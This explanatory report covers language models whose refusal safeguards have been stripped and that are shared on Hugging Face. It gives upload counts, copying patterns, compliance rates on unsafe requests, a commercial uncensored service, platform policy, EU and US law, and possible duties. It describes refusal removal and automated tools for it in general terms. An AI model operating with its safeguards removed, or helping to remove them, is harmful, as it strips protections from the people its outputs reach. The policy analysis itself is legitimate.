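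10a Labs searched Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, for 55 terms linked to removing safeguards, some in Chinese or Japanese. It also went through everything published by 15 producers it already knew. It found 17,727 repositories, which are pages holding a model's files, and sorted them with a language model. The language model classed 3,471 as original stripped models, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 as repackaged copies, usually compressed to run on home computers. That is about 2.4 copies per original. Another 725 were merged models or malicious training data, and the remaining 30% of repositories were false hits.

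These totals could be too high or too low. The language model assigned labels in a single pass, nobody checked them by hand, and its error rate is unknown. The search would miss models whose makers avoided the usual terms, and it didn't cover private collections or other platforms. The totals may also include models that are advertised as stripped but still refuse many requests.

One producer also raises the average of 2.4. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of that producer's 192 models, or more than nine per model. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9.

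Production sped up after November 2025, when a tool that automates the removal of refusals became popular. Producers published about 338 original stripped models a month over the next four and a half months, up from about 89 a month over the previous 22 months.

An earlier count, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), found 8,608 repositories on the same platform up to September 2025. Subtracting this total from the later one would not measure growth, because Sokhansanj counted originals and copies together, went back further, kept ambiguous cases, and used search terms such as "roleplay" and "unlock", which also match models that nobody has stripped. Even with these broad criteria, the 8,608 repositories were well under 1% of the more than 2 million models on the platform.

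Sokhansanj also looked at downloads, which 10a Labs did not. The repositories had about 43 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38 million of a single popular Qwen model. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because one person may download the same model many times and one copy can serve many people.

He also tested 20 of the modified models and five intact ones on 50 unsafe requests. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the intact ones with 19.2%. 10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the modified models, from a preliminary version of the study. The groups weren't matched pairs, partial answers counted as compliance, and some requests were classed as unsafe only because they tested Chinese rules on social stability. Still, models labelled "uncensored" seem to refuse about a fifth of such requests on average, so the label is only a rough guide to what a model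 will do.

What people build with stripped models is harder to establish. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that use or recommend one. Its language model classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud, and the other 75% as ambiguous. The report gives no figure for harmless applications. "Ambiguous" covers anything that could serve both good and bad ends, which is true of most software, and the 1,643 include many general chatbots and document-processing tools. Most also seem to have a small audience, since together they had just over 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, or about seven each on average.

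### What deleting an upload achieves

Deleting an original doesn't delete its copies, which belong to other accounts and are sometimes on other platforms. A compressed copy is also a different file, so a search for files identical to the original won't find it.

Stripped models are harder to remove when there are more copies. If a platform finds and deletes 90% of stripped uploads, and each upload has the same chance of being found regardless of the others, a model uploaded once has a 10% chance of staying available. The chance that at least one upload survives rises to 34% with four uploads (1 − 0.9⁴) and 65% with ten. In practice, copies often share a name, so finding one helps a platform find the rest, but it cannot delete copies saved on people's hard drives.

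People also make more copies when they expect a ban. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, said it would ban models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how the site's users organised an archive and moved the models to Hugging Face. The same could happen with language models. The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals told NPR that he is working to keep it available if platforms take stripped models down.

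Repackaging is concentrated in fewer accounts than production, which gives platforms some leverage. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that produce stripped models, 61% of which had published only one. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies. Stripped models are just 6% of the converted models published by one of those three, so it could probably leave them out without changing much else. If all three stopped, new compressed versions would appear more slowly, at least until others took over, which might not take long because much of the work is automated.

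One of the three accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs says copies of the models persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many, so it is unclear how much harder removal made them to get.

Repackagers may also matter less than their number of uploads suggests. In Sokhansanj's data, compressed versions made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. However, he inferred compression from labels that are often missing, and the 10.1% figure is hard to reconcile with the 21.5% of all downloads that went to the largest account in his study, which 10a Labs lists as a repackager. His clearer finding is that five accounts, whether or not they were repackagers, had 60.6% of downloads, and 20 accounts had 85.8%. Action against a few accounts would therefore affect most of what people currently download, but people who looked further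 could still find models elsewhere.

Making stripped models less convenient to install may work better than reducing their supply. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, before the surge in stripped models and at about the time that a separate registry made it easy to install a model with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention that registry, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. A single family of stripped models, which the registry offers by default, is used in 30% of the applications. The timing doesn't prove that the registry caused the growth, but if it did, removing a few models from its default list could reduce casual use more than deleting thousands of obscure uploads.

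### What the main platform forbids

Hugging Face's content policy bans some harmful content but doesn't deal clearly with the removal of refusals. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces a clause, tracked in May 2026, that bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". This clause fits a model trained and advertised for hacking fairly well, but it may or may not cover a general-purpose model that will write malicious code if asked.

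A second clause could reach further. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, users must take appropriate steps before uploading content to minimise the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Removing a model's refusals increases that risk. However, ConductAtlas describes the clause as one for Australian users, so it may not bind everyone. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts if it decides that a model breaks the rules.

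In practice, Hugging Face has mostly left stripped models alone. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that somebody had removed their safeguards. Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remain. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the same investigation, adds that Hugging Face removed the model in early October, and that its maker still had others on the platform, including one that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

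If the platform removed that model because of how it was marketed, uploaders can easily evade the rule by deleting the word "offensive" from the description and leaving the weights unchanged. A rule about what models do would be harder to evade but much more expensive to enforce. The platform would have to run each model on test requests or rely on automatic checks of the weights, which make a fair number of mistakes.

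Malware is easier to check for because it can be found in the files. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026. Five contained hidden malware, including two "uncensored" models from the same account. Users had downloaded the five models a total of 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and a copy of one was still on another registry. People who download stripped models can also be victims, and checking files for malware protects them whatever the platform's policy on refusals.

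Hugging Face generally favours restraint. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) makes consent the central value and says that the company prefers to let users and model owners settle conflicts, "intervening only when necessary". Under its *Moderation* guide, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This is transparent, but it also publicises the model, which is awkward if the complaint is that the model is dangerous.

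Some of the specialists 何 quotes want Hugging Face to do more. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, sees a clear risk in giving these models away and thinks the platform should discuss its hosting policy, though he accepts that the models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, who studies technology ethics, thinks the benefits don't justify the risk, especially since nobody controls a model after release. Andrew Arditi, whose team identified the refusal direction in 2024, would look for a middle way that lets people customise models without removing nearly every safeguard.

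Instead of deleting stripped models, platforms could show a warning, leave the models out of search results, or require users to log in. However, Sokhansanj notes that a third party's copy often lacks the login requirement that the original developer imposed. A platform would therefore have to apply any restriction to copies as well.

### Renting a stripped model

A company that runs a stripped model and sells access to it lets people use the model without owning the hardware.

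Selling access to uncensored models used to be rare. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 offered by a large reseller of access to language models. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned its own stripped model and offers several uncensored products at different prices. Other accounts made 73 repackaged copies of the commissioned model, so a commercial product became freely available alongside hobbyists' models.

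A more capable model went on sale at the end of August 2026. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that a Palo Alto startup launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards, weeks after Z.AI released the original. In October, Wright reported that the startup had added a cheaper version, in the same week that websites around the world went offline to fix newly disclosed flaws in the programming language PHP.

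The startup says its model is for offensive security work, simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, and testing AI agents. Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026) explains that a bank needs access to a stripped model to learn what an attacker could do with one. The company also says the model keeps nearly all its ability in coding and security. That is plausible given earlier findings about knowledge, but the supporting scores come from the company's own tests, and its table shows closed models still ahead on some of them.

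According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), the seller's service won't produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. The company therefore accepts that a model should refuse some requests, but disagrees with other developers about which ones. These limits also weaken the claim that security work requires a model with no limits.

Its critics object to the business itself. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, fears a grey market for companies that want models without safeguards. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, is shocked that American companies can commercialise dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Pixel Magazine argues that sparing customers from downloading and running a huge model also makes the model easier to misuse.

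A paid service that runs a stripped model is much easier to supervise than a download. The seller can check who its customers are, keep records, look for signs of an attack and close accounts. A regulator might prefer a service that does these things well to free distribution of the same model. A service that does none of them is as easy to get as a download, and it also supplies computing power that most people could not afford.

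Platforms that run models as well as store them are in a similar position. In July 2026, a European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in a photo on a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). France's High Commissioner for Children then referred the matter to the European Commission, a police reporting service and the media regulator (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). The harm was much more direct than with a language model, but the case suggests that officials will turn to the platform when they can't easily pursue the individuals who made a tool.

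### What the law reaches

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, and someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the new version if the modification is large enough. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission suggested a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Removing refusals takes far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Computing power for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens of text, so if the model stays the same size, a modifier would have to train it on about a third as much text as the original developer did to reach that level. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 5 trillion. The long retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens, or 0.006% of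 those 5 trillion. Removing refusals usually takes far fewer, and an edit to the refusal direction needs no training.

The guidelines set a fallback threshold for modifiers who can't find out how much computing power the original model's training took. For ordinary general-purpose models, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. By that estimate, training a model of 8 billion weights on 300 million tokens would take 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁸, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is less than a two-thousandth of the threshold. Training a small adapter takes somewhat less.

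A lawyer could argue that the compute threshold shouldn't settle the question. The Commission presents it only as an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and removing refusals may increase risk considerably while adding little capability. Compute is a very poor measure of whether a model still refuses, even though it is a reasonable measure of how much the model has learned. Unless the Commission departs from its threshold, though, most people who strip models don't become providers. Even if they did, their duties would cover only the modification.

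The Act requires more of developers. It exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk, which is presumed for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with deliberate attacks, and reduce the systemic risks they find. The EU's voluntary code of practice, also from July 2025, asks signatories to make these models' safeguards robust enough against attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. Since no published method makes refusals withstand determined fine-tuning, a developer of open weights can hardly meet this standard with refusals alone. It would need to show that the model lacks the dangerous capability, or that the remaining risk is acceptable without refusals.

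Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores other people's files must let users report illegal content, and can become liable if it knows about such content and leaves it up. But other laws define what is illegal, and a language model isn't obviously illegal just because it answers every request.

American rules cover even less. 商傳媒 reports that the Trump administration's voluntary framework for pre-release safety checks, introduced in August 2026, doesn't apply to open-source models, and that no federal policy requires developers to build in specific safeguards. In April 2026, members of the House of Representatives watched a demonstration of stripped models. One of them, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that such software was available on "kind of the black market", but NPR pointed out that the models and tools are on ordinary public websites.

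California's SB 53, the state law on frontier AI, doesn't exempt open weights. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the largest of them have to publish a safety framework. Later fine-tuning by the same developer counts towards the total. Somebody who strips refusals from another company's model hasn't done that training, so the law appears not to cover them. It probably doesn't cover a company that only rents out the stripped model either.

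### Where a duty could go

These laws focus on the original developer, the only party that can act before copies exist. Lawmakers could also place duties on other parties, but each option has a serious drawback.

| Who | Possible duty | Best objection |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Test a stripped version before release, and withhold the weights if it is too dangerous | Every legitimate user loses the model because of what a few people might do |
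| Modifiers | State what they removed, and keep refusals on the most dangerous subjects | Many are anonymous and abroad, so only the conscientious would comply |
| Platforms | Remove or restrict stripped models, including copies | Copies move elsewhere, and the files don't show whether a user is a defender or an attacker |
| Hosting services | Check customers, keep records and stop misuse | Attackers can run smaller models at home, while honest customers lose privacy |

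Duties on modifiers are probably the hardest to defend. With more than 1,000 producers, most of whom have published a single model, enforcement would cost a lot and achieve little. Opponents could also argue that people should control the software on their own computers. A voluntary norm might do better. A modifier could in principle remove only the refusals that hinder legitimate work and keep those about pathogens. Popular modifiers could adopt this version of Arditi's middle way without waiting for a law, though it would not stop anyone from removing more refusals.

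Duties on hosting services are easier to enforce, because there are few such companies and they have addresses and bank accounts. These companies are also best placed to supply the large models that most people can't run themselves. Attackers can still use smaller models at home, but those are usually less capable. Privacy is a more serious problem for defenders who handle stolen credentials, as Hugging Face did in July. A rule could allow for this by letting vetted organisations run stripped models privately.

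Platforms could deter many casual users by making stripped models harder to find, since a handful of accounts serve most of the downloads. This would do little to stop a determined group, which needs only one surviving copy. It is also likely to become less effective as smaller models improve and the tools for removing refusals get easier to use, because a person who can strip an intact model in a few minutes doesn't need to find a stripped one. Platforms would then have to restrict the intact model as well, which is much the same as asking its developer not to release it.
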